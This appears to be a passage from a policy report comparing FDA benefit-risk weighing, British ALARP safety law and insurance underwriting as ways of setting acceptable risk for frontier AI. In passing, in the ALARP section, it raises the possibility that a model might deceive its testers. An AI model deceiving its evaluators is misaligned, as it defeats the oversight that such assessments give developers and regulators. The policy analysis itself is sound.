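American law requires the FDA to weigh a device's probable benefit to health against its probable risk of injury or illness, which the FDA does without a fixed formula. It considers what kind of benefit the device provides, how large the benefit is, how likely a patient is to experience it and how long it lasts. It also considers how severe, frequent and lasting the harms are, including complications of surgery and the consequences of a false test result. Other factors are the quality of the evidence, the seriousness of the disease, the other treatments available, how far training or warnings could reduce the risk, and patients' views.

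In a hypothetical example from the FDA, an implant for a severe chronic disease substantially helps 75 percent of patients, but 1 percent die from the surgery. The FDA would probably approve it, because the patients have tried everything else and most would accept the risk. The FDA also describes a real case, in which it turned down an implant for monitoring heart failure that kept patients out of hospital for about three days. Implanting it required a two-day stay, and saving one day did not justify the risk of surgery, especially since similar monitors that needed no implantation were already on sale.

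Another invented example shows why counting benefits and harms is not enough. A blood test sorts women with suspicious mammograms into those who need a biopsy now and those who can wait. In a study of 400 such women, 100 of whom have cancer, the test clears 228 to wait. Of these, 225 are healthy and avoid an unnecessary biopsy, but three have cancer and would be treated later. The test spares 75 women a biopsy for each cancer it misses.

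That exchange does more good than harm if a missed cancer is 50 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, but more harm than good if it is 100 times as bad. The maker tries to avoid weighing these harms by comparing its test with current practice. Only 1.3 percent of the women the test clears have cancer, and doctors already let women with less worrying mammograms wait when about 2 percent of them have it. The FDA replies that cancers in the two groups may not be equally dangerous, and that nobody has weighed the different kinds of benefit and harm against each other. It might well refuse approval. The sample is also small. With three cancers among 228 women, the true rate could be nearly 4 percent at 95 percent confidence, about twice the maker's limit.

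### Measuring how much risk patients accept

Patients are the obvious people to ask for the missing weights. Ho, Saha and colleagues (2016) report in *A Framework for Incorporating Patient Preferences Regarding Benefits and Risks* that patients vary greatly in how much risk they will accept for the same benefit. Two people with the same disease and the same facts can reasonably make opposite choices. They consider preference studies most useful when the balance between benefit and risk is close, or when patients may see it differently from doctors and regulators.

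Few people can say what chance of death they would accept for a given improvement. In a discrete-choice experiment, researchers infer it from the choices people make. They show each participant a series of paired imaginary treatments that differ in several features, and ask which treatment in each pair the participant would choose. One treatment might offer a large weight loss with a one in 1,000 chance of death, while the other offers half as much weight loss with no risk of death.

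From the answers, a statistical model estimates how much each feature adds to or subtracts from a treatment's appeal, which economists call its utility. The maximum acceptable risk is the highest chance of a given harm that patients would accept for a given benefit. At that level of risk, the harm cancels out the benefit exactly:

*maximum acceptable risk = utility of the benefit ÷ utility lost per unit of risk*

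Suppose a benefit adds 0.6 units of utility and each percentage point of added mortality subtracts 0.5. The maximum acceptable risk is then 0.6 ÷ 0.5, or 1.2 percentage points. The units of utility are arbitrary, but they cancel in the division.

The usual model also predicts what share of people would choose the treatment over no treatment. If the treatment's net utility is V, that share is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−V). At a mortality risk of 0.5 percentage points, V is 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35, and about 59 percent of people would choose the treatment. At 1.2 points the split is even, and at 2 points about 40 percent would choose it.

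An average can conceal serious disagreement. In the same example, half of the patients might lose 0.25 per percentage point of risk and the other half 0.75. The average is still 0.5, but the more tolerant half would accept up to 2.4 points and the more cautious half only 0.8. A treatment with a risk of 1 point would look acceptable based on the average, yet half of the patients would refuse it. Ho and colleagues also list the threshold technique, which can show such differences directly. Researchers offer a participant a benefit at a certain risk, then raise or lower the risk until the participant's answer changes. The risk at which it changes is that participant's maximum acceptable risk.

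The calculation also assumes that each additional percentage point of risk matters as much as the last, but some people care far more about going from no risk to a small risk. And if the researchers never showed anyone a risk above 1 percentage point, a result of 1.2 points is an extrapolation.

### The obesity survey and the Maestro implant

The FDA sponsored the first study of this kind designed to inform its decisions on devices. In a discrete-choice experiment, 540 American adults with a body mass index (BMI) of at least 30 chose between hypothetical weight-loss devices that differed in effectiveness, safety and other features. The researchers used the results to build a calculator that estimates the smallest weight loss patients would require to accept a device's risks, and the highest risk of death they would tolerate for a given weight loss. For example, a risk-tolerant patient would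 require a loss of about 10 percent of body weight, lasting five years, to accept a one in 10,000 chance of death.

The FDA drew on the survey when it reviewed the Maestro system, an implant that reduces appetite by blocking signals in the nerve between the stomach and the brain. Innolitics' *MAESTRO RECHARGEABLE SYSTEM*, which reproduces the FDA's summary of the evidence, describes a trial that assigned 162 people to a working device and 77 to a sham. After a year, the first group had lost 24.4 percent of their excess weight (weight above a BMI of 25), and the second had lost 15.9 percent. The difference of 8.5 percentage points fell short of the trial's target of 10, and the device also missed its targets for the share of patients who lost a substantial amount. Serious problems linked to the device affected 3.7 percent of the first group, well below the limit of 15 percent, and nobody died.

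The FDA approved the implant in January 2015 anyway. According to The Hospitalist, the agency cited the trial, the support of most of its advisory panel, and the survey's finding that a group of patients would accept the risks for the expected weight loss. Nutrition Insight's *FDA approves first of kind device to treat obesity* adds that the panel saw signs in the 18-month data that the weight loss would last, and that the maker had to follow at least 100 patients for five years. Because the agency relied on this evidence together, the approval does not show whether the survey changed the outcome.

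The survey could measure tolerance as finely as one death in 10,000, but the trial was too small to measure the death rate that precisely. With no deaths among 157 people who received a working implant, the trial could only rule out a death rate above roughly 2 percent at 95 percent confidence, which is about 190 times as high. However carefully the maker surveyed people about their tolerance, it would still have needed some 30,000 patients and no deaths to rule out a rate above one in 10,000.

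### Dialysis at home without a partner

The FDA's decision on home dialysis shows more clearly what a preference study can contribute. Patients with kidney failure can clean their blood with a machine at home, but because rare accidents can be serious, the approved instructions called for a trained partner to be present. This kept people who lived alone from using the machine and made others depend on a relative's schedule.

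NxStage, which makes these machines, studied whether patients would accept the risk of using them without the partner. The FDA's *Patient Preference Information (PPI) in Medical Device Decision Making* reports that some patients were willing to, and that this informed the agency's decision to let patients use the machines at home alone.

It was enough that some patients would accept the risk, because the change didn't force anything on the others. A patient who found the risk too high could still have a partner present or go to a clinic.

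The FDA replaced its 2016 guidance on patient preferences on March 30, 2026, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *A decade later, FDA updates its patient preference information guidance*. The FDA's training presentation *Incorporating Voluntary Patient Preference Information over the Total Product Life Cycle* explains that the earlier version dealt mainly with the decision to approve a finished device. The new one covers a product's whole life, from choosing what to build to monitoring devices on sale, and adds an appendix on methods of analysis. Preference studies remain voluntary, and the FDA says that including one does not change its standards of review. Drug regulators are moving in the same direction. Medmarc's *FDA Updates Patient Preference Guidance* reports that an international body released a draft guideline on such studies for medicines in November 2025.

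### Tolerances the FDA has published

The FDA now states its tolerances in numbers for one class of device, those for weight loss. Its final guidance, issued in March 2026, sorts these devices into four categories by how much more weight patients lose than a control group and how long they use the device. Each category has a grid that compares this benefit with five grades of side effects, from those that need only simple remedies to death. The grid rates the frequency of each grade as favorable, uncertain or unfavorable, and the device as a whole gets the worst of these ratings.

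One of the agency's hypothetical devices produces 3 percent more weight loss than a sham after six months, and 1 percent of patients suffer life-threatening complications. The grid rates it unfavorable. Another device produces 10 percent more weight loss after a year, and 2 percent of patients have such complications. The grid rates this one "uncertain" despite the higher risk, because the benefit is much larger.

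Hogan Lovells' *FDA finalizes guidance on weight-loss devices* contrasts these grids with a 2012 proposal by FDA reviewers, which started from a device's risk and set the weight loss it had to produce. The riskiest devices would have needed 13 percent more weight loss than a sham after three years, while the safest would have needed only 5 percent after six months. Under either approach, a manufacturer knows in advance roughly how much risk the FDA will accept for a given benefit. The grids guide the FDA's judgment, and it can depart from them when other factors justify doing so. They are still more specific than anything in the AI frameworks, in which no developer says how much benefit would justify a given level of harm.

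### Where the method works for AI

The method suits an AI product whose users bear the risk, agree to it and can be counted, such as an app that adjusts insulin doses for adults with diabetes. Researchers can measure in a trial how much the app steadies blood sugar and how often it causes dangerously low blood sugar. They can also ask patients how many dangerous lows they would accept for steadier blood sugar, and anyone who dislikes the tradeoff can keep calculating doses by hand.

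A general-purpose AI model is harder to assess than a medical device because it has no single intended use. The FDA weighs a device's benefits and risks for a stated purpose and group of patients, while people use the same AI model to write software, draft letters and ask about symptoms. A developer could assess the main uses separately, but a large benefit to programmers would not show that the risk to patients is acceptable.

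The FDA's rules of evidence would also distort the result. The FDA generally counts only risks supported by valid scientific evidence, not "theoretical" ones. This makes sense for a pacemaker, whose common faults appear in trials and laboratory tests. For a frontier model, the same rule could exclude a disaster that has never happened while counting every benefit that users already enjoy. Even if capability tests counted as evidence of such a risk, as laboratory tests do for devices, they would not show how often the harm would occur, so the regulator would still have nothing to weigh against the benefit.

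The FDA and AI developers also treat alternatives differently. The FDA is stricter when a good alternative exists, because patients have less need for a risky new device. It rejected a permanent birth control implant partly because safe and effective methods already existed. AI developers, by contrast, tend to cite rival models to show that their own marginal risk is small. If they followed the FDA's reasoning, they would also ask how much benefit the new model adds. Even a small additional risk is harder to justify if rival models already provide most of the benefit.

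### People who never agreed

The method fails when the people harmed are not the people who chose the product. The FDA's guidance on trials of new devices, *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations* (2017), describes informed consent as a process that lets individuals apply their own tolerance of risk. Researchers must tell them about the foreseeable risks and the alternatives, and give them time to decide without pressure. The FDA does count a trial's benefits to others, such as knowledge that may help future patients, but the participants have agreed to take the risk for their sake.

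A frontier model can put people who don't use it at risk for the benefit of those who do. Suppose a model raises everyone's chance of dying in an engineered pandemic by one in a million per year. That is a hundredth of the risk acceptable to a user who would tolerate one in 10,000 per year in exchange for the model's help. Among 8 billion people, the added risk would cause an average of 8,000 deaths a year. If a billion people use the model, about 7,000 of those deaths would be among people who don't. Even a perfect survey of users would not show what risk the other 7 billion people would accept.

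Non-users may benefit too, for example if the model speeds up medical research. A government can weigh that benefit on their behalf, but this doesn't mean they have consented to the risk. People also impose risks on strangers in ordinary life, as drivers do on pedestrians. But lawmakers set speed limits and require insurance, and they don't consult only drivers about how much danger is acceptable.

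Consent also lets the FDA accommodate patients who disagree about a device, because it can approve the device for those who want it and more cautious patients can decline. Individuals can't opt out of the risk of a pandemic caused by frontier AI. If 60 percent of the public would accept a yearly risk of one in 10,000 and 40 percent would accept no more than one in a million, a government still has to choose a single level for everyone.

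### Asking citizens instead

One reply is to survey the whole public. Researchers could ask citizens to choose between pairs of imaginary AI policies that differ in the expected gains in income or health, the yearly chance of a disaster and the length of any delay. They could then calculate a maximum acceptable risk, as they do for patients. Unlike the participants in Fischhoff's 1978 survey, these citizens would have to give something up for more safety. The survey would also include people who never use AI and would give a legislature better information than a company's guess about how much risk the public will accept.

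Citizens would have a harder task than patients, however. People with obesity know what the condition is like, and many have tried other treatments. Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe or the prosperity that developers promise, so citizens' answers would depend heavily on how the researchers described those outcomes. Citizens would also have to judge very small probabilities, and if they treat one in 10,000 and one in a million as much the same, the calculated limit could be wrong by a factor of 100.

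A majority's answer also wouldn't be consent in the medical sense, where patients accept a risk to themselves. Citizens who say yes would be accepting the risk on behalf of neighbors who said no as well. Democracies make such decisions about power stations and airports, but through laws that the losing side can contest and later repeal. A survey could inform such a law without replacing it. The survey would also leave out foreigners, who would be just as exposed to a pandemic as citizens of the developer's country.

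Even if everyone accepted a limit, a regulator would need to know whether the actual risk was below it. The FDA learned from the obesity survey what risk of death patients would tolerate, but the maker still had to run a trial to find out how dangerous the implant was. If a government learned that its citizens would accept a one in a million yearly chance of an AI disaster, it would still need an estimate of the actual chance, which no trial can provide.

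## Reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable

British safety law starts from what more a company could reasonably do to reduce risk, not from how much risk people would accept. Under its "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) rule, a company that meets every published limit may still have to spend more on safety.

### The test from Edwards v National Coal Board

The key case is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal considered whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is a narrower term than "physically possible". The mine's owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may leave a measure out only by showing "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant by comparison.

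A £3 million barrier that prevents £2 million worth of harm would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under *Edwards*, a company might well have to build it anyway, because a cost of one and a half times the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. The company also has to prove that the cost is grossly disproportionate, so it loses if the evidence is unclear.

HSE tells its inspectors to count the cost of installing, running and maintaining a safety measure, plus any lost productivity, and to subtract whatever the company gains from it. The inspectors do not consider whether the company can afford the measure.

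### Three bands of risk

The *Edwards* test sets no upper limit on risk, so HSE added one, above which cost is no excuse. It did so after Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended in 1986 that it publish guidelines on tolerable risk. The result was HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), which it revised in 1992 and later extended to other industries. HSE now sorts risks into three bands:

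| Band | Yearly risk of death for one person | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | above 1 in 1,000 for workers or 1 in 10,000 for the public | reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits, except in rare cases |
| Tolerable if ALARP | between those limits and 1 in a million | adopt further measures unless the cost is grossly disproportionate |
| Broadly acceptable | below 1 in a million | keep up precautions and take any reasonably practicable step that remains |

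HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that kill many people at once. It regards the risk of an accident causing 50 or more deaths at a single major industrial site as intolerable if the estimated chance is more than 1 in 5,000 per year.

HSE describes these figures as guidelines to be applied with common sense, and concedes that the limits for individuals "rarely bite". In 1999/2000, about one construction worker in 21,000 died at work, far below the limit of 1 in 1,000. Most British industry therefore operates in the middle band, where the duty to keep looking for further ways to reduce risk matters more than the limit.

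### Where the figures came from

HSE set the limit for workers by looking at the most dangerous ordinary jobs. It found that substantial groups of workers, including miners at the coal face, roofworkers and offshore oil workers, normally accepted a yearly risk of at most about 1 in 1,000. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots faced a higher risk.

HSE then divided that figure by ten to get the limit for the public, 1 in 10,000, and noted that this was roughly the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. The lower boundary, 1 in a million, was about the risk of being electrocuted at home, which people know about but do not change their behavior to avoid. Michael Barnes, who led a later inquiry into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point, wanted a public limit of 1 in 100,000. HSE adopted his figure as a benchmark for new nuclear power stations but kept 1 in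 10,000 as the limit for industry in general.

The criterion for 50 deaths goes back to Canvey Island, an industrial area on the Thames. After a safety study led to improvements there, HSE calculated that the chance of a major accident with more than 1,500 casualties had fallen to about 1 in 5,000 per year. Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. Because that calculation was for 1,500 casualties, not 50 deaths, the criterion is better understood as a rounded political judgment than as a calculated result. HSE thought society might tolerate a risk of up to 1 in 1,000 per year where it had little choice about a danger. The Thames Barrier was designed to the same standard for the risk of a freak tide overtopping it. HSE thought people could reasonably demand less risk where they had a choice, as with nuclear power.

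All of these figures are based on comparisons with risks people already tolerate, so they share the weakness of Starr's method. But an error in the limit matters less under ALARP than under other approaches, because the limit only determines when a company can no longer cite cost as a reason not to reduce a risk. A company below the limit must still justify every safety measure it declines. Elected ministers also approved the Canvey Island figure, whereas no AI company's threshold has that approval.

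### How a company applies the rule

A company starts with good practice, meaning the controls that HSE has recognized as satisfying the law for a given hazard. For everyday hazards it can usually stop there, because whoever established the practice has already weighed its costs and benefits.

Where good practice is missing or insufficient, the company lists further measures. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn document on major chemical hazards, reduced this stage to two questions: "What more can I do to reduce the risks?" and "Why have I not done it?" The only acceptable answer to the second question is that the cost of the measure is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

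To compare the cost of a safety measure with the reduction in risk, a company needs a value for preventing a death. HSE used about £1 million in 2001 and £1.65 million in 2008. A value of £1 million means that an average person would pay about £10 to reduce their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, not that a particular person's life is worth £1 million.

Suppose a chemical plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 50 people, and a new shut-off system would halve that chance for ten years. The calculation, with a round value of £2 million per death prevented, runs as follows:

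- The system removes a 1 in 20,000 chance of the accident each year.
- Over ten years, it prevents 50 × 10 ÷ 20,000 = 0.025 expected deaths.
- The benefit is worth 0.025 × £2 million = £50,000.
- With a disproportion factor of 10, the company must spend up to £500,000.

The company would have to buy the system at £400,000 but could refuse it at £600,000. If several measures pass the test, it must choose the combination that leaves the least risk, even if a cheaper one would reduce risk nearly as much.

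The factor of 10 is a matter of judgment, as HSE has no formula for setting it. In *Edwards*, Lord Justice Tucker said that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry, and HSE infers that the factor should rise with the risk. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, HSE's instructions for inspectors of hazardous sites, suggests a factor of at least 1, and possibly 2, for risks close to broadly acceptable, and at least 10 at the boundary with the unacceptable band. The plant in the example has half the maximum tolerable chance of such an accident, so a factor near 10 is reasonable.

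The chance of the accident matters just as much, and HSE warns that estimates of it can be wrong by ten times or more. If the true chance is 1 in 100,000, the most the company must spend falls from £500,000 to £50,000, even with the same factor. If it is 1 in 1,000, the plant is over the limit and the company must reduce the risk almost regardless of cost. Engineers can at least narrow the range using records of how often valves, pumps and alarms fail.

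### Limits mistaken for targets

Practitioners often misapply the limits. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, draw on their experience as safety consultants. They focus on a common technique in which engineers estimate how often an accident would happen with the existing barriers and add protection if the estimate exceeds a target.

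Stanley and colleagues warn that people using this technique commonly lose sight of ALARP. An engineer who gets the risk just under the target may stop there, even though a cheap valve could reduce it by another 90 percent.

Another mistake is to apply a limit for a whole site to a single accident scenario. For example, the limit for a site might be a 1 in 5,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 50 people. If each of the site's ten storage tanks has that chance of such an explosion, each tank meets the limit on its own, but the site's total chance is about 1 in 500, ten times the limit. Engineers also confuse individual with societal risk, for example by tightening the individual limit tenfold because ten people are exposed. The individual limit applies to each person separately, however many others are exposed.

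The consultants propose starting from the middle of the tolerable band instead of its upper edge, then dividing by ten to allow for other accidents at the same site. For an accident with ten deaths, this gives a target of 1 in 100,000 per year at an existing site. The target for new sites is ten times as strict because they can include better protection from the start. The consultants acknowledge that dividing by ten is only a rule of thumb, since a site may have three serious scenarios or 40.

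In ALARP's defense, these are errors in applying it, and HSE's guidance warns against most of them. Companies must still consider further measures when the risk is below the limit, and HSE tells them to assess the risk from the whole system rather than from each hazard separately. If 20 AI models each had a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of causing a disaster, the combined chance would be about 1 in 250. Still, specialists were making these errors 17 years after HSE published its general criteria, and AI developers would be starting with less experience.

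In 1988 Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) suggested a limit of one considerable accident in 10,000 years for a whole program of modern nuclear reactors. By 1992 it had decided that it could not say how many reactors would be tolerable, because nobody knew how risky future designs would be and competing utilities would propose new stations one at a time. It set a limit for each plant instead. An AI regulator would also have to choose between an overall limit and a limit for each model, with competing developers releasing models far more often than utilities build power stations.

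### The complaint that ALARP demands too much

The British nuclear industry has the opposite complaint. Nuclear Engineering International quotes critics who say that ALARP sometimes works as "a ratchet that demands ever-lower risk levels", even where the benefits are negligible. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* rejects that reading. A company need not install every conceivable control, and a high standard does not become compulsory just because a few firms have adopted it. But the critics object to how the rule is applied, and a cautious inspector may ask for more than the written rule requires.

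A judge in the later case of *Baker v Quantum* also objected to the gross disproportion test on legal grounds, calling it "an unjustified gloss on statutory wording" because the law requires only what is reasonably practicable. *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk*, a commentary by the law firm Burges Salmon, explains that a government-commissioned review has taken up this point and recommended that the test should be whether a measure is proportionate, considering the level of risk among other things. If that came to mean a factor of 2, the chemical plant in the example would have to spend up to £100,000 on its shut-off system, instead of up to £500,000.

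The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) also proposed that the government, rather than individual regulators, should define how much risk is tolerable. According to Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026), the government accepted all 47 recommendations in March 2026. But Wangmo's *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (2026) reported at the end of September that some clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late. Anyone who applies the gross disproportion test to AI is therefore using a test that Britain may soon change.

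### Trying the rule on AI

ALARP works well for AI harms that are frequent enough to measure. The imaginary dosing system from earlier causes an estimated 2.5 deaths a year, and each patient's risk of 1.25 in a million is just inside the tolerable band. The dose cap would prevent 2.25 of those deaths a year, a benefit worth £4.5 million at £2 million per death. With a disproportion factor of 2, which suits a risk so close to the broadly acceptable band, the company must install the cap if it costs no more than £9 million a year. Hospitals could investigate overdoses and find out within a few years whether the estimate of 2.5 deaths was roughly right.

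A frontier developer faces a harder calculation. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year, each death prevented is worth $10 million, and the disproportion factor is 10. The developer must then spend up to $100 million per expected death, so it must adopt the safeguard if this averts ten expected deaths a year. For a disaster that would kill ten million people, that means reducing its yearly chance by one in a million. Small changes in that figure reverse the verdict:

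| Reduction in the yearly chance of ten million deaths | Expected deaths averted per year | Most the developer must spend per year | The $1 billion safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | $10 billion | required |
| 1 in a million | 10 | $1 billion | just required |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | $100 million | not required |

Nobody can check which row is correct. If a safeguard reduced the yearly chance of disaster from three in a million to two in a million, the difference would not show up in any record that people could collect in time to use it. Two honest analysts could make probability estimates that differ by a factor of 100, and they would reach opposite conclusions under the rule, even though every other number in the calculation looks reliable.

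The burden of proof partly addresses the difficulty of estimating probabilities. Under *Edwards*, the company has to show gross disproportion, which a developer cannot do if it cannot estimate the probability of harm. HSE tells inspectors to take a precautionary approach when there is good reason to believe that serious harm could occur, even if it is unlikely, and when the science is too uncertain for a cost-benefit analysis to rule a measure out. In those cases, companies should adopt measures that are reasonable on their face.

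For AI, this approach favors safeguards whose value does not depend on a precise estimate, such as protecting a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) from theft. It is less useful for deciding when to stop adding safeguards. After a developer pays for a $1 billion safeguard, someone could propose a second and a third, and the developer could not prove that any of them was grossly disproportionate. The standard of "reasonable on its face" gives little guidance when one expert considers a six-month delay an obvious precaution and another considers it absurd.

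HSE's upper limit on individual risk does not help either. If a disaster has a 1 in 5,000 chance of happening each year and would kill ten million of the world's 8 billion people at random, each person's yearly risk is 1 in 4 million. That is within the broadly acceptable band, even though the disaster would cause an average of 2,000 deaths a year. Only a limit on societal risk could rule it out, and HSE's criterion for 50 deaths would have to extend to events that kill 200,000 times as many people. HSE says the criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid even for a burst dam or a crush at a sports stadium.

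### Which costs count

ALARP also treats costs differently from the methods that AI companies use now. HSE counts only the sacrifice made by the company that creates the risk. That could include the profit a developer would lose by delaying a model, but not the benefits its users would miss. The FDA, by contrast, treats the benefits patients would lose as central to its decision. For a model that could speed up medical research, applying ALARP strictly might therefore require a delay that causes more deaths than it prevents. A government could correct for this by weighing benefits to society in addition to applying ALARP.

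The effect on rivals raises a similar problem. HSE gives the example of a railway that raises its fares, after which some passengers might travel by car instead, which is more dangerous. The railway need not consider this, because it controls only one of the many things that affect people's choices. HSE thinks such effects are for the government to consider. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could not easily justify refusing a safeguard by arguing that its cost would drive customers to a less careful competitor. Anthropic's argument about developers with the weakest protections setting the pace would be for a government to judge, and would not be a reason for one company to accept more risk.

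### Good practice that nobody has settled

British companies can avoid most of these calculations because good practice already exists for most hazards. HSE accepts several sources of good practice, including laws, official codes of practice, published standards and guidance agreed by an industry body. It consults employers, unions and specialists before deciding which practices satisfy the law. A practice that every firm in an industry follows does not necessarily qualify, and HSE can withdraw its approval of a practice when better technology appears.

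AI has many of the same kinds of documents but no agreed set of controls. Even the EU's Code of Practice leaves the hardest part, setting the criteria for accepting risk, to the companies.

For new technologies, HSE advises companies to follow good practice where it exists and work from first principles on the rest. An AI developer could borrow established practices for computer security, staff access and incident reporting. It would still have to work from first principles to assess whether a model might deceive its testers, and that assessment would again depend on an uncertain probability.

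It is still reasonable to build up good practice, because a regulator could require specific controls, such as a minimum standard of protection against theft, without estimating the chance of catastrophe for each model. Developers would then spend less time defending doubtful estimates. HSE's experience suggests that good practice controls risks effectively in most cases. But that experience comes from industries where people learned from accidents which practices failed, and an AI developer cannot wait for a catastrophe to find out whether its controls were adequate.

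### Bringing ALARP into AI safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British nuclear operators have used safety cases since 1965, and several AI companies and government researchers have begun to adapt them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that these adaptations leave out much of what made the original method useful.

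Feakins and colleagues object that developers mostly write AI safety cases after a model is finished, and base them on tests that did not reveal dangerous behavior. Aircraft makers also test their products, but their case for safety rests on engineering decisions throughout design and production. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to record hazards and the steps taken against them from before training until the model is retired.

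In one example, a model can help with weapons because its training data include relevant information that the developer cannot fully remove. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and, because this is imperfect, adds further protections. Someone responsible for the risk then decides whether to accept what remains or spend more on reducing it. Under the "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) test, the developer may release the model once the effort or expense of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

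The paper introduces ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) to address a problem in assessing extinction risk. If a model has even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the harm may seem infinitely severe, and multiplying infinite severity by any nonzero probability gives an infinite risk. The paper suggests that ALARP eases this difficulty because it lets a developer proceed at some point despite the remaining risk.

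That is true of ALARP as a procedure, but its comparison of cost and benefit has the same problem. If the harm is infinite, no finite cost can be disproportionate to reducing it. Even if the harm is limited to the deaths of 8 billion people, reducing its yearly chance by one in a billion would avert eight expected deaths. Nobody could detect such a small change in probability, but at $100 million per expected death, the developer would have to spend up to $800 million a year to achieve it.

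The proposal is more convincing as a way to make developers explain their safety decisions. A safety case built around ALARP would list the measures a developer considered and rejected, with the reason for each. Outsiders could see, for example, that the developer had rejected a three-month delay or a stricter limit on access, and what it thought that would have cost. Current frameworks rarely provide this information. A reviewer often wouldn't need to know the probability of disaster to spot a cheap measure that the developer had missed.

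Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI lacks the regulations and industry standards that other safety cases draw their requirements from. They also let the "risk owner", normally the developer, decide about residual risk. In Britain, a company also makes this decision first, but an inspector can reject its reasoning and a court can convict the company. A developer that adopted ALARP voluntarily could call a safeguard grossly disproportionate without having to prove it to anyone.

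## Pricing and limiting risk, as insurers do

If a developer wrongly judges its own safeguards to be good enough, other people may bear much of the harm. An insurer that covers the developer has to pay for the mistake, up to an agreed amount. Insurers rarely publish an acceptable level of risk, but their contracts imply one.

### How a contract expresses a tolerance

An underwriter, who assesses risks for an insurer, first decides whether to cover a customer. If they agree, they set a price, called the premium, and a deductible, the part of each loss that the customer pays. The contract also caps the insurer's payout, excludes some causes of loss and imposes conditions.

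For example, an insurer might offer a hospital that uses the imaginary dosing system $5 million of cover for $100,000 a year, with a $50,000 deductible. It might exclude harm to newborns and require the hospital to keep the dose cap switched on. These terms show that the insurer will accept the risk to the hospital's other patients at that price and with that safeguard, but not how many deaths it would consider acceptable. An insurer may cover a dangerous activity for a high premium and turn away a safer one because the customer will not pay enough.

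The premium starts from the expected loss. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to handle customers' orders, and the underwriter estimates a 2 percent chance per year of a $500,000 loss:

- The expected loss is 0.02 × $500,000 = $10,000.
- The underwriter adds $4,000 because the estimate is uncertain, which makes $14,000.
- Expenses such as salaries and brokers' commissions take 30 percent of the premium, so the $14,000 has to be the other 70 percent. The premium is $14,000 ÷ 0.7 = $20,000.

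The insurer expects to pay out half of its premiums in claims, a loss ratio of 50 percent. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) puts the usual target between 40 and 60 percent. With the extra $4,000, the insurer breaks even on average if the true chance of a loss is 2.8 percent, but loses money if it is 3 percent.

A deductible and a cap reduce the insurer's share. With a $50,000 deductible and a $300,000 cap, the insurer would pay $300,000 of the $500,000 loss and the customer would bear the other $200,000. The insurer's expected cost would fall to $6,000.

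For a new technology, the 2 percent is the hard number to estimate. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating it from tests of how often a system fails in realistic use. Deliberate attempts to break the system would show how bad a failure could be, and usage records would show how often the customer relies on the system. The underwriter would then adjust for the system's design, the customer's industry and the chance that one cause leads to many claims. Unlike past claims, such tests describe the system the customer uses today. But they measure errors, so the underwriter must also estimate how many will lead to lawsuits and what courts will award.

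Outsiders can sometimes infer an insurer's estimate of a risk from its premium. Trout describes a 1981 study that did this for American nuclear power and found that insurers were assuming about one serious accident every 400 reactor-years. A government-commissioned report had estimated one every 20,000. A 1992 review of the accident record found that the insurers' estimate was closer. Premiums could reveal similar information about AI, but only for harms that insurers cover.

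### What the solvency standard protects

Suppose the insurer sells 1,000 of these $20,000 policies to unrelated customers. It collects $20 million, spends $6 million on expenses and has $14 million left for claims. It expects 20 claims and can pay for 28. By chance alone, it will have more than 28 claims in about three years out of 100.

Insurance regulators therefore also require insurers to hold capital. The European Union's Solvency II rules require enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. For these 1,000 policies, such a year would bring about 32 claims costing $16 million, so the insurer would need roughly $2 million beyond its premiums. The sum is this small only if the losses are independent.

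The solvency standard is a more complete statement of acceptable risk than any in the AI companies' frameworks. It specifies the harm (an insurer that cannot meet its obligations), the period (a year), the maximum probability (one in 200) and who sets it (EU lawmakers). But it limits only the insurer's risk of running out of money, not the risk to people its customers might injure.

A developer might have $50 million of cover and a one-in-50 chance each year of causing a disaster that does $2 billion of damage. An insurer with $50 million ready could pay its share and stay in business. The victims would have to seek the other $1.95 billion from the developer, which might not have it. If the yearly chance rose to one in ten, the insurer would charge more but still need only $50 million to pay the claim. The standard helps victims whose claims the policy covers, because the insurer is likely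 to have the money to pay them.

### Which AI risks insurers can cover

Insurers have long used lists of criteria to judge whether they can cover a new kind of risk. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) condenses one such list, published by Baruch Berliner in 1982, into six criteria and applies them to AI.

| Criterion | Why an insurer needs it | AI risk that strains or fails it |
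|---|---|---|
| Losses happen by chance | A loss that is bound to happen is a cost, not a risk to share | Data theft from an agent that reads private files, takes in outside content and can send messages |
| Someone can estimate their likelihood and size | Otherwise the premium is a guess | Bias in decisions about jobs or loans |
| Losses are independent | Many customers' premiums have to pay for a few customers' losses | Failure of one model that thousands of companies use |
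| The largest possible loss is bounded | The insurer has to hold enough capital | Failure of a widely used model whose customers keep multiplying |
| Both sides can accept the price | Otherwise nobody buys or sells the policy | Failure of a widely used model, where an adequate premium would exceed what customers would pay |
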